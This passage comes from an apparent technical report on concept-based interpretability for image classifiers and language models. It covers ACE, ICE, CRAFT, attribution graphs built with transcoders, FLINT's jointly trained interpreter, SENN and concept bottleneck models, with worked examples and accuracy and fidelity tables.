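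For "police van", ACE found that tyres and the police logo mattered but asphalt didn't. For "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training pictures and found jerseys in 48 of them, which makes the result believable. The jerseys' rank is less certain than their discovery, because ACE uses TCAV, which exposes it to the sign-counting problem, and because ICS ranked the ball first when Schrouff and colleagues tested the same class.

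Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the attributes without counting signs. When they removed the five highest-ranked attributes from pictures that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of those pictures. They also scattered pieces of the four most important attributes at random over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network gave the right label to more than 80% of these jumbled pictures. For example, patches of zebra skin were enough for it to answer "zebra" without the animal's shape.

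ACE's main weakness is that its segments don't come from the model. In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) argue that the segmentation program doesn't use the network's internal representations, so ACE explains regions of images rather than the network's attributes. They add that a network trained on whole scenes may respond strangely to an isolated, enlarged segment. Each segment also belongs to just one group, so ACE can't represent a region as mostly wheel and partly road.

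### Factorising a layer

ICE, which Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, developed to fix these problems, works on the hidden-layer values directly. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a coarse grid over the image, with a list of channel values at each position. ICE stacks the lists from every position in every picture of a class into one large table, *V*, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

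V ≈ S × P, with no negative numbers in S or P

In this non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), each row of *P* is an attribute, written as a direction across the channels, and *S* records how strongly each attribute is present at each position.

Suppose a layer has three channels, and ICE learns the direction (2, 1, 0) for wheels and (0, 1, 3) for cargo bed. A position with values (4, 3, 3) is then two parts wheels and one part cargo bed, since 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). The middle channel responds to both attributes, and the factorisation divides its value between them.

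The next step can be computed exactly in many networks, because they average each channel over the grid and apply a linear read-out. An attribute's weight for a class is the dot product of its direction and the class's channel weights. If "truck" gives every channel a weight of 0.5, the weight of wheels is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the weight of cargo bed is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. These are the weights in the truck example at the start of the report. An attribute's contribution to a picture's class score is this weight times its average activation over the grid.

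The weight is the same for every picture, so ICE gets local and global explanations from one set of numbers. But *S* × *P* only approximates *V*, and the difference between them also affects the model's score. ICE doesn't assign that effect to any attribute, although Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error.

Zhang and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) so that attributes could add up but never cancel out. They compared it with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard factorisation that allows negative numbers. PCA preserved the model's predictions best, with NMF close behind and clustering last, but people found PCA's attributes much harder to recognise. Participants saw a highlighted part of a picture and chose which of five attributes it belonged to, so the score expected from guessing was 20%. In one of the three settings,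 they scored 74% with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA. NMF's advantage over PCA was clear in every setting, but its advantage over clustering was statistically significant in only one.

#### Breaking attributes into parts

CRAFT, the method used in the astronaut example, also uses NMF but applies it to crops of the pictures. It collects every picture the model assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly, because a dictionary built only from correct predictions could miss the causes of mistakes.

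CRAFT's most distinctive feature is recursion. Networks gradually merge everything that belongs to a class toward the output, so an attribute in a late layer may be an unreadable mixture. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which that attribute is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the attribute's parts may still be separate.

CRAFT draws a heat map of each attribute for its local explanations. For the global explanation, it varies the attributes' activations and calculates a Sobol index for each attribute, which is the share of the variation in the model's output that involves that attribute, alone or in combination with others. The index measures the effect of large changes, so it avoids the noise in gradients that affects TCAV. But the index has no sign, so it can show that snow matters to "shovel" without showing whether snow counts for or against it.

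### One dictionary per class or one for the whole model

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually learn a new dictionary for each class. Zhang and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Ten attributes per class would give 10,000 in total, with no link between the wheels in the truck dictionary and the wheels in the bus dictionary. Elisha and colleagues' more recent method, ConEx, is also class-specific. It uses language and image-segmentation models to propose attributes such as "blue eyes" for huskies and locate them in pictures, then averages each attribute's importance over the class. Because the proposals don't come from the classifier's hidden layers, ConEx could miss an attribute that is important to the classifier but absent from descriptions of huskies.

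Class-specific dictionaries make it hard to find a problem that affects many classes. Achtibat and colleagues could use channel 361 to trace a watermark from safes to mops because all classes share the same channels. With separate dictionaries, an auditor would have to find the watermark in each class and then recognise that it was the same one.

Geng and colleagues measured how widely explanations share attributes. Their method, VisionLogic, uses the values that enter a classifier's final linear layer. For each picture, it adds up their contributions, largest first, until the total gives the same label as the full model. The typical picture required only one value in ResNet-50 and seven in Swin-T, the most of the four networks tested. In another network, ConvNeXt, a single value was part of the explanation for at least 1% of the pictures in each of 534 classes.

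A shared dictionary also makes it easy to compare how often an attribute is active with how often it matters. For one class in a fourth network, a value was active in 78% of the pictures but was needed to reproduce the label in only 10%.

The drawback of a shared dictionary is that the same number may mean different things in different classes. Geng and colleagues set a separate activation threshold for each class partly because a value might represent ears in one class and roofs in another. A dictionary built only for trucks doesn't have to cover foxes or churches, so its attributes should be easier to interpret. Class-specific dictionaries are therefore sensible for studying one class, but a search for unknown shortcuts needs a shared dictionary.

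### Dictionaries for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands. Learning a separate dictionary for every possible output would be impractical, so researchers learn one that covers all kinds of text. They can't use individual neurons as the attributes, because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more attributes than it has neurons by spreading each attribute over many neurons.

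A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, is meant to undo this. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its training balances reproducing the original activity accurately against using few directions. This resembles ICE's factorisation, but ICE describes one class with perhaps ten attributes, while a language-model dictionary can have millions.

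Ameisen and colleagues use a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces its input, whereas a transcoder takes the input to part of the model and predicts that part's output, so its features can replace that part of the calculation. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. Their largest dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

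#### Explaining one prompt

The local explanation is the graph of features for a single prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so they remove the least influential features and group similar ones by hand.

Their graph for "36+59=" has parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and another computes its last digit using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model gave 98 with high confidence. The last digit was wrong but the tens digit was still right, which is consistent with separate paths. People don't usually add this way, so they would be unlikely to include these features in a list of attributes to test.

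The graph leaves out some parts of the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between words. When they asked the model to choose the year the Second World War ended from a list, the graph showed that it copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. The dictionary also misses some of the model's activity, which appears in the graph as unexplained errors. These errors took up almost the entire graph for a request to write malware in jumbled capital letters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making these graphs with other companies' models, likewise describes the graphs as partial.

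### Interference in the global weights

In principle, the same dictionary also gives a global explanation. Every feature writes to the model in certain directions and reads from it in another. The weight from feature *s* to feature *t* is the dot product of the two:

V = (sum of the directions in which *s* writes before *t* reads) · (direction in which *t* reads)

This weight is the same for every prompt. A table of all such weights would show how the features are connected, except for the connections that pass through attention.

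Some weights between features come only from interference. In a layer with only two values, at most two features can have directions at right angles, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them. Suppose a feature for baseball writes along (1, 0) and a feature for chemistry reads along (0.6, 0.8). The weight between them is 0.6, even if baseball and chemistry never appear in the same text. On a page about baseball, the first feature pushes the second up slightly, but not enough to switch it on, so the weight has no effect on the model's output. When millions of features share a few thousand dimensions, the table of weights contains many connections like this.

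An attribution graph largely avoids the problem of interference because it includes only features that are active on the prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give this as the main reason their team studied single prompts. They regard interference as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

The size of a weight is a poor guide to whether it matters. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model name a game, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. They then multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

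adjusted weight = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features and E is the average over a large collection of text. Baseball and chemistry are never active together in the example, so their adjusted weight is zero. The adjusted list for the game feature made much more sense and kept sensible connections from the original, such as one to "Ultimate frisbee".

This adjustment can miss important connections. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the adjustment hides the connection between them. In Claude, for example, features for well-known people suppress features for "can't answer", which helps determine whether the model attempts a question. The adjustment also makes some tiny weights look important merely because their features often occur together.

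The adjusted weights also depend on the collection of text, so the weights we can interpret describe the model's average behaviour on those texts. Most of the weights that apply to every prompt remain impossible to interpret.

Restricting a global explanation to one task works better. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 possible prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were understandable. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for answers ending in 5. The result is a global explanation of how the model adds small numbers, and it generalises the graph for 36 + 59. Nobody has yet produced a comparable explanation of everything a language model does.

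### Choosing the size of the dictionary

The analyst decides how many attributes are found inside a model, and there is no single correct number. Zhang and colleagues tried dictionaries of 5 to 50 attributes per class, and larger ones reproduced the model's predictions more accurately. With 30 or more, replacing the original model with the simplified one reduced accuracy by only 2 to 5%. But a longer list is harder to read.

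Changing the number of attributes can also change the attributes themselves. When PCA adds an eleventh attribute, the first ten stay the same, but NMF calculates a new set. "Wheels" in a dictionary of ten might become "tyres" and "hubcaps" in a dictionary of fifteen, and the other attributes might change too. An auditor who reported that wheels were the most important attribute could get a different answer by changing only the number of attributes.

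The same thing happens in language models, where researchers call it feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries produced narrower features. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers, which leaves oddities such as a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

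Analysts also have to choose a layer. Boubekki and Clemmensen grouped the internal values of a frozen network and predicted the class from the groups alone. On a set of 200 bird species, the original network was right 79% of the time. Predictions using groups from its last block of layers were right 75% of the time. Combining the last three blocks gave more detailed maps, but accuracy was only 53%.

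Still, the attributes are not imaginary, since suppressing the features for a 6 changed the model's answer in a way that the graph could largely explain, whatever size of dictionary the researchers chose. But the number of attributes, and any ranking of them, partly reflects the analyst's settings. The usual remedy is to group narrow features by hand, but this is slow, and the right groups may differ from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues would prefer dictionaries with several levels, so that "wheels", "tyres" and "hubcaps" could all exist at once. CRAFT's recursion already does something like this for images, although a person still decides which attributes to break down.

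## The case for training an interpreter alongside the model

The methods in the last section take a model's hidden layers as they are. Ordinary training shapes those layers only to get the labels right, so they may not divide neatly into attributes a person would recognise. When Parekh and colleagues ran ACE on small networks for photographs and sketches, most of the groups were meaningless, mixing unrelated bits of object and background. They attribute this to ACE's similarity measure, which works for networks trained on ImageNet but not for theirs. They propose learning the attributes while training the model, so that the hidden layers can adjust to both tasks.

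Parekh and colleagues argue that predicting and interpreting are related but different tasks. A prediction should be correct, while an interpretation should be short, understandable and consistent with the prediction. A weighted sum of a few attributes is easy to read but may be too simple to classify photographs well, so a single model doing both jobs may lose accuracy. They therefore use two models. The predictor, *f*, can be any deep network. The interpreter, *g*, takes the outputs of the predictor's hidden layers as its input, so the two share most of their calculations.

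They call this problem supervised learning with interpretation. Ordinary supervised learning adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors on labelled examples. Here, training adjusts both models to reduce the sum of two losses:

prediction loss(*f*) + interpretation loss(*f*, *g*)

The interpretation loss depends on both models, so training can reduce it by changing the predictor as well as the interpreter. If the predictor *f* is already trained, it stays fixed, the prediction loss drops out of the objective, and the problem becomes ordinary post-hoc interpretation.

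### How FLINT works

FLINT, short for Framework to Learn with Interpretation, is their solution for image classifiers. A picture *x* passes through the predictor in the usual way. FLINT also sends the values from one or two late hidden layers, written *f*ᵢ(*x*), into a small network Ψ with about three layers. Ψ outputs one number for each attribute in the dictionary, and none of these numbers can be negative. They are the activations, φ(*x*). A linear read-out with weights *W* then turns them into class scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

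φ(*x*) = Ψ(*f*ᵢ(*x*)), *g*(*x*) = softmax(*W*ᵀφ(*x*))

The read-out uses the same arithmetic as the truck example, but Parekh and colleagues note that a decision tree could replace it. *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (2025) uses such a tree for a program that predicts which pieces of software contain faults. Training the tree and the predictor together pushes the predictor towards decisions that the tree can express.

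The interpreter adds few parameters and little training time to a large model. For a version of ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 11 million parameters, the interpreter has 530,000 parameters and makes training take about 10% longer. For a much smaller network that recognizes handwritten digits, training with the interpreter takes about twice as long.

### What each loss does

The prediction loss is cross-entropy, which rises as the predictor gives the correct label a lower probability. The interpretation loss has three parts, and the analyst sets their weights, β, γ and δ:

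interpretation loss = β × output fidelity + γ × reconstruction + δ × conciseness and diversity

The output fidelity loss is −Σ *g*(*x*) · log *f*(*x*), summed over the training pictures. It penalises the interpreter for favouring labels to which the predictor assigns low probability. No other part of the loss involves the read-out weights *W*, so without this term they would keep their random starting values and the interpreter's labels would be arbitrary.

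The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the original picture and a version that a third network, called a decoder, redraws from the attributes alone. When Parekh and colleagues removed this loss, explanations still used few attributes, but most of those attributes responded to no consistent pattern. A few such attributes remained even with the loss in place, so it encourages recognisable attributes but doesn't guarantee them.

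Conciseness and diversity both use entropy, which measures how evenly a set of numbers is spread. FLINT first converts the activations *v* into shares *p* that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*v*ₖ), entropy = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

With three attributes, the activations (4, 0, 0) have an entropy of 0.18, and (4, 4, 4) have the maximum entropy of 1.10. Lowering the entropy for each picture therefore favours explanations that use few attributes. On its own, though, this would allow the interpreter to use the same attribute for every picture.

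To prevent this, FLINT also raises the entropy of the average activations over a batch of pictures. If three pictures have activations (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), the average is the same for every attribute and its entropy is 1.10. If all three have activations (4, 0, 0), the entropy is 0.18. Together, the two entropy terms reward the interpreter for using few attributes per picture but many across the batch.

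Entropy doesn't limit the size of the activations. It is the same for (104, 100, 100) as for (4, 0, 0), because only the differences matter. Parekh and colleagues found that this often made training go badly, so they added an L1 penalty, which is a constant η times the sum of the activations. An L1 penalty alone is a common way to get short explanations, but adding the entropy terms removed nearly one more attribute per explanation on a set of sketches. Too large a penalty reduces fidelity, which fell from about 91% to 83% when they raised η from 3 to 5.

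#### Attributes that merely repeat the label

These losses allow a useless solution. If the three pictures in the batch above belong to three different classes, each attribute may just be a class label under another name. The explanation would then be that the model predicts "truck" because the truck attribute is active.

Parekh and colleagues included the diversity term partly to discourage attributes that each belong to a single class. The problem still occurred when the interpreter read the last block of ResNet18, and only one attribute was active for any picture. Setting β, the weight on output fidelity, too high had the same effect. Their remedies were to read earlier layers and to reduce β.

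Both remedies can reduce fidelity. The interpreter agreed with the predictor on 78% of the sketches when it used the ninth convolutional layer and on 96% when it used the sixteenth. The layers closest to the output therefore give the best fidelity, but they are also the most likely to produce attributes that repeat the label, so high fidelity is a good sign only if the attributes are also informative.

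#### Adding the losses in stages

Using every loss from the start often made training fail. FLINT therefore uses only the prediction and reconstruction losses for the first two epochs (passes through the training pictures), which gives the predictor reasonable accuracy. It adds the output fidelity loss in the third epoch and the conciseness and diversity losses in the fourth.

The exact epoch at which the output-fidelity term is added to training matters little, as long as the interpreter has enough time to learn. In a 25-epoch run on small photographs, fidelity stayed between 93% and 94% when the term was added anywhere from the third to the tenth epoch. When it was added in the twenty-fourth, fidelity fell to 86%, and the average explanation grew from 2.6 attributes to 4.5.

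### Relevance for one picture and for a class

An attribute's local relevance is its contribution to the predicted class, divided by the largest absolute contribution in the same picture:

*r*ⱼ(*x*) = φⱼ(*x*)*w*ⱼ / maxᵢ |φᵢ(*x*)*w*ᵢ|

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of attribute *j* for the predicted class. Relevance lies between −1 and 1. The global relevance of an attribute for a class is its average local relevance over the training pictures that the model assigns to that class, correctly or not.

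The final explanations are lists. Parekh and colleagues define the local explanation as the attributes whose local relevance exceeds a chosen threshold, and the global explanation as the pairs of class and attribute whose global relevance exceeds it. For the two truck images, the calculation gives:

| Attribute | Contribution in A | Relevance in A | Contribution in B | Relevance in B | Average relevance |
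|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cargo bed | 1.0 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Sky | −0.5 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the local explanation contains wheels and cargo bed for image A, but only cargo bed for image B. The global explanation of "truck" contains both attributes, so a user who read only that explanation could wrongly assume that the model had used wheels in every truck picture.

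Sky appears in none of the lists. The threshold is positive, so an attribute that counts against a class can never appear, even if its relevance is −0.9. This makes the lists shorter, but an auditor who wants to know what stops the model from predicting "truck" has to look at the relevance values.

The lists are short enough to read in full. For ten classes of sketches and 24 attributes, only 24 of the 240 class-attribute pairs had a global relevance above 0.2. For ten classes of small photographs and 36 attributes, 32 of the 360 pairs did. One attribute was relevant to both trucks and cars and seemed to respond mainly to wheels, judging by pictures the researchers altered to strengthen it. In clothing pictures, a long-sleeve attribute was relevant to pullovers, coats and shirts. Because all classes share one dictionary, a user has to work out what such an attribute means only once.

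### Accuracy and fidelity

Parekh and colleagues tested FLINT on four sets of small images with ten classes each. MNIST contains handwritten digits, FashionMNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 colour photographs and QuickDraw people's quick sketches. They compared its accuracy with that of the same predictor without an interpreter and with SENN, a single network that makes its predictions through learnt attributes. The figures are percentages of test pictures:

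| Dataset | Predictor without FLINT | FLINT predictor | FLINT interpreter | SENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.5 |

Training the predictor with an interpreter barely reduced its accuracy. This also held on two harder datasets, one with a hundred kinds of object and the other with two hundred species of bird, where accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. These results support the main practical argument for using two models, that the predictor doesn't have to become simpler to be explained.

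For fidelity, they compared FLINT with two older methods. LIME fits a separate simple model around each input, and VIBI trains one model to approximate the predictor on all inputs. The table also includes FLINT's post-hoc version, which explains the predictor from the first column of the previous table and leaves it unchanged:

| Dataset | FLINT, trained together | FLINT, post-hoc | VIBI | LIME |
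|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 95.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.5 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 31.5 |
| QuickDraw | 90.8 | 90.5 | 78.6 | 76.3 |

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with LIME and VIBI is unfair, because those methods use only the predictor's inputs and outputs, while FLINT uses its hidden layers. The post-hoc results suggest that access to the hidden layers explains most of FLINT's advantage. Training the predictor and interpreter together clearly improved fidelity only on CIFAR-10. The post-hoc version there gave output fidelity half the weight, so joint training may not account for the whole improvement. On FashionMNIST, the post-hoc version did better.

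FLINT's explanations were also much shorter than SENN's, in which most attributes counted as relevant at low thresholds. To check that the interpreter depends on its attributes, Parekh and colleagues shuffled the attribute activations within each picture. The accuracy of FLINT's interpreter fell by 74 to 88 percentage points, while SENN's fell by 0.3 on QuickDraw and at most 17.5 elsewhere. So FLINT's interpreter relies on which attributes are active, but the test doesn't show whether the predictor does.

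Someone still has to choose how many attributes the dictionary contains. On QuickDraw, the interpreter agreed with the predictor on only 19.5% of pictures with four attributes, compared with 57.6% with eight and 90.8% with 24. Very small dictionaries also produced muddled attributes that covered too many classes. Parekh and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest number beyond which fidelity on held-out pictures rises little.

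In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) arrived at a very similar design. They added a branch for attributes to an ordinary classifier, with a decoder and a fidelity loss, and trained everything together. Without attribute labels, their interpreter agreed with the classifier on 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 90% of ImageNet pictures. Removing the decoder raised accuracy slightly but made the attributes hard to understand.

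The 99% is less impressive than it looks. Sarkar and colleagues used ten attributes for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and each attribute described a single class, which is close to the useless solution above. Their ImageNet result is more informative, because 100 attributes had to cover 1,000 classes. Tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat shared one attribute. But predicting the label from the attributes alone lowered accuracy from 65% to about 59%.

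### When the two models disagree

The most serious objection to using two models is that they can disagree. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies of FLINT's predictor and interpreter differ by only half a percentage point, but the two models disagree on 6.8% of pictures because they make different mistakes. FLINT's definition of a local explanation requires both models to choose the same label, so those pictures have no proper explanation.

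Parekh and colleagues argue that many disagreements between the predictor and the interpreter are mild. On QuickDraw, where fidelity was lowest, the predictor's label was among the interpreter's top three for 96.9% of pictures. The attributes might still help to explain a label that the interpreter ranked second. The predictor was right about a label that the interpreter left out of its top three in only 141 of 20,000 test pictures.

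Parekh and colleagues examined some of the inputs on which FLINT's interpreter disagreed with the predictor. Three sketches that the predictor correctly labelled "apple" didn't look like apples, and a statistical test confirmed that they were far from typical apple sketches. Parekh and colleagues therefore suggest that disagreement could serve as a warning that a prediction is less trustworthy. Such a warning would be useful, but the disagreement also means that FLINT may fail to explain the strange cases that people most want explained.

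Even when the two models agree on a label, the interpreter may not explain how the predictor reached it. The models share their early layers but compute their outputs separately, so the predictor could reach "truck" using evidence that never enters the interpreter. For this reason, Parekh and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness. They say that anyone who needs a guarantee can discard the predictor's last layers and use the interpreter to make the decisions. The explanation would then describe the calculation that produced the label, and the deployed model would be smaller.

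#### The cost of deploying the interpreter

This reply is sound, but it gives up the main advantage of having two models. In the first tests the loss of accuracy was small, between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points on three datasets and 3.7 on FashionMNIST. The loss is larger on harder tasks. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) compared FLINT's interpreter with an ordinary classifier on larger photographs. The interpreter was 3.4 points less accurate on 200 bird species (77.2% against 80.6%) and 6.3 points less accurate on 196 car models (76.0% against 82.3%). Their newer method, VisCoIN, came closer to the ordinary classifier's accuracy on both, even though it leaves the classifier frozen.

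The most direct test of joint training comes from sound. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, let an interpreter make the final decisions about ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 short recordings of 50 everyday sounds. They trained it in three ways:

| Training | Accuracy on ESC-50 |
|---|---|
| Interpreter added to a finished classifier | 65.4% |
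| Both together, with the correct labels used to train the predictor | 70.1% |
| Both together, with the correct labels used to train the interpreter directly | 64.4% |
| Ordinary classifier, for comparison | 82.5% |

Joint training gained almost five points over the post-hoc version. The interpreter also did better when it imitated a predictor trained on the correct labels than when it was trained on those labels directly. A second model can therefore be useful during training even if nobody keeps it afterwards. But the best of the three interpreters still scored 12 points below the ordinary classifier. On a larger collection of music, the joint and post-hoc versions did equally well, and both nearly matched the ordinary classifier.

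### From images to sound and language

The audio work began with a post-hoc system. In *Listen to Interpret*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022) designed it to produce explanations that people could hear, because few users can read a spectrogram (a chart of a recording's frequencies over time). For example, if a home security system reports an alarm, its owner should be able to listen to the part of the recording that triggered the report.

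The method first uses NMF, the factorisation behind ICE, to learn a dictionary of about 100 frequency patterns from the training recordings. The interpreter takes the classifier's hidden layers as input and estimates how strongly each pattern is present at each moment. As in FLINT, two losses constrain the interpreter. The patterns must add up to something close to the original recording, and a linear read-out of their activations must reproduce the classifier's output. The system then calculates each pattern's relevance with FLINT's formula, keeps the patterns above the threshold and turns them back into sound.

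Making the attributes audible had a mixed effect on fidelity. On ESC-50, the main version of the system matched the classifier's label for 65.7% of recordings, compared with 73.5% for FLINT and 27.7% for VIBI. On noisy street recordings from New York, where several labels can apply at once, it scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.82 for FLINT. FLINT's attributes can't be played as sound, so a user would need another way to find out what they mean.

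Jayneel Parekh, FLINT's first author, later worked on large multimodal models, which combine a language model with a network that processes images. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) study one word at a time. For "dog", they collect the model's hidden-layer values from many pictures whose captions include that word and factorise them into 20 attributes. They use a relative of NMF that allows negative hidden-layer values but keeps the activations at zero or above. Users can view each attribute both as a set of pictures and as a list of related words.

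This method has no interpreter and leaves the multimodal model unchanged. Parekh and colleagues aim to describe what the model represents when it produces "dog", so they measure how active each attribute is in a picture but not how much it contributes to producing the word. They note that users could add a measure of importance to explain the output itself.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) applies the idea of training an interpreter to language models. An encoder reads one layer of a language model and rewrites its values using 16 active attributes from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder then uses these attributes to predict the text that comes next. The encoder and decoder learn together from ordinary web text, without labels. At this stage the target is the real text, not the language model's output, so a low error would show that the attributes carry useful information. FLINT's output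 fidelity loss instead trains the interpreter to match the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

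## The case for models that decide through their attributes

Parekh and colleagues suggest letting FLINT's interpreter make the decisions when someone needs a guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Models that are interpretable by design work this way from the start. They compute the attributes first, then compute the answer from the attributes alone. No separate calculation produces the decision, so the explanation can't diverge from it. The usual motivation, given in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025), is that post-hoc explanations are often fragile or unfaithful, whereas the structure of these models shows the reasons for a prediction.

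Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, also argue that models that decide through their attributes are easier to test. Suppose a linear classifier can detect "narrow joint space" in the hidden layers of a model that grades knee x-rays. It is unclear how to change the hidden-layer values so that only this attribute changes, so it is hard to check whether the grade depends on it. If the model instead represents the attribute as a single number and uses that number to compute the grade, anyone can change the number and see whether the grade changes.

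### Self-explaining neural networks

SENN, the model that Parekh and colleagues compared with FLINT, is an early design of this kind. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built it by loosening a linear model. SENN keeps the weighted sum but lets a neural network choose new weights, called coefficients, for every input:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + θ₂(*x*)*h*₂(*x*) + … + θₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

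Here *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of attribute *i* and θᵢ(*x*) is its coefficient. The product θᵢ(*x*)*h*ᵢ(*x*) is the attribute's contribution, and the contributions add up to the class score, so the model produces a local explanation with every prediction.

With no limit on the coefficients, this would be an ordinary deep network with attribute names attached. SENN therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

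penalty = ‖∇*f*(*x*) − θ(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)‖

*J*(*x*) is a table of how fast each attribute changes as each pixel changes. The first term is how the score responds to a small change in the pixels, and the second is how it would respond if the coefficients stayed fixed.

For example, suppose a model has one input *x*, one attribute equal to *x*, and a coefficient also equal to *x*, so that *f*(*x*) = *x* × *x*. At *x* = 3 the coefficient is 3, which suggests that a small increase in *x* raises the score by three times as much. The true rate is 6, because the coefficient rises too, and the penalty is the difference between the two rates, 3. Reducing the penalty makes the coefficients change slowly, so the model behaves much like a linear one near any one picture.

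On handwritten digits, SENN's accuracy fell only from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. The explanations can also be useful when the model is wrong. SENN labelled one photograph of a deer "ship", and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

However, SENN has no single table of weights for a class. The coefficient for wheels might be 1.5 in a side view of a truck and 0.4 in a picture of a truck in deep snow. Both local explanations are exact, but neither coefficient applies to every truck. The penalty doesn't help, because it only compares inputs that are very close together, and two photographs of trucks rarely are. An analyst can average the contributions over many trucks, but that average describes those photographs and isn't a rule the model applies to new ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe their model as interpretable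 locally but not globally, and say that a globally interpretable one would have to give up capacity.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) makes the same trade-off in a newer design that also learns its attributes without labels. Each attribute is either present or absent, and has a list of numbers that records further detail, such as a vehicle's colour and size. A small network turns that list into the attribute's weight for each class. The model came close to the accuracy of ordinary classifiers while using few attributes, at most 30 for the 200 classes of one image collection. But the user sees only the attribute and its weight for a given picture, and can't tell whether the vehicle's colour or its size determined the weight.

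### Concept bottleneck models

A model with fixed weights does have a global table. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network predicts attributes that people have named and labelled in the training data, and the second part predicts the answer from those attributes alone. Koh and colleagues built one model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten attributes, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to have one unit per attribute and add a loss that trains each unit to match its label.

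The second part of the bird model is linear. Its fixed weights are the global explanation, and multiplying each weight by the predicted value of its attribute gives the local explanation for one photograph, as in the truck example. The second part of the x-ray model is a small three-layer network, so it has no single fixed weight for each attribute, but a user can still change one attribute and see how the grade changes.

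Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training teaches the second part from the true attributes, while sequential training teaches it from the first part's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce

label loss + λ × attribute loss

A large λ keeps the attributes close to their labels, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary network. The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3:

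| Training | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays, the bottleneck slightly reduced the error. Doctors use the same attributes to assign the grade, which probably helped. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the ordinary network. On birds, even the best bottleneck model made more mistakes than the ordinary network.

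#### Correcting an attribute

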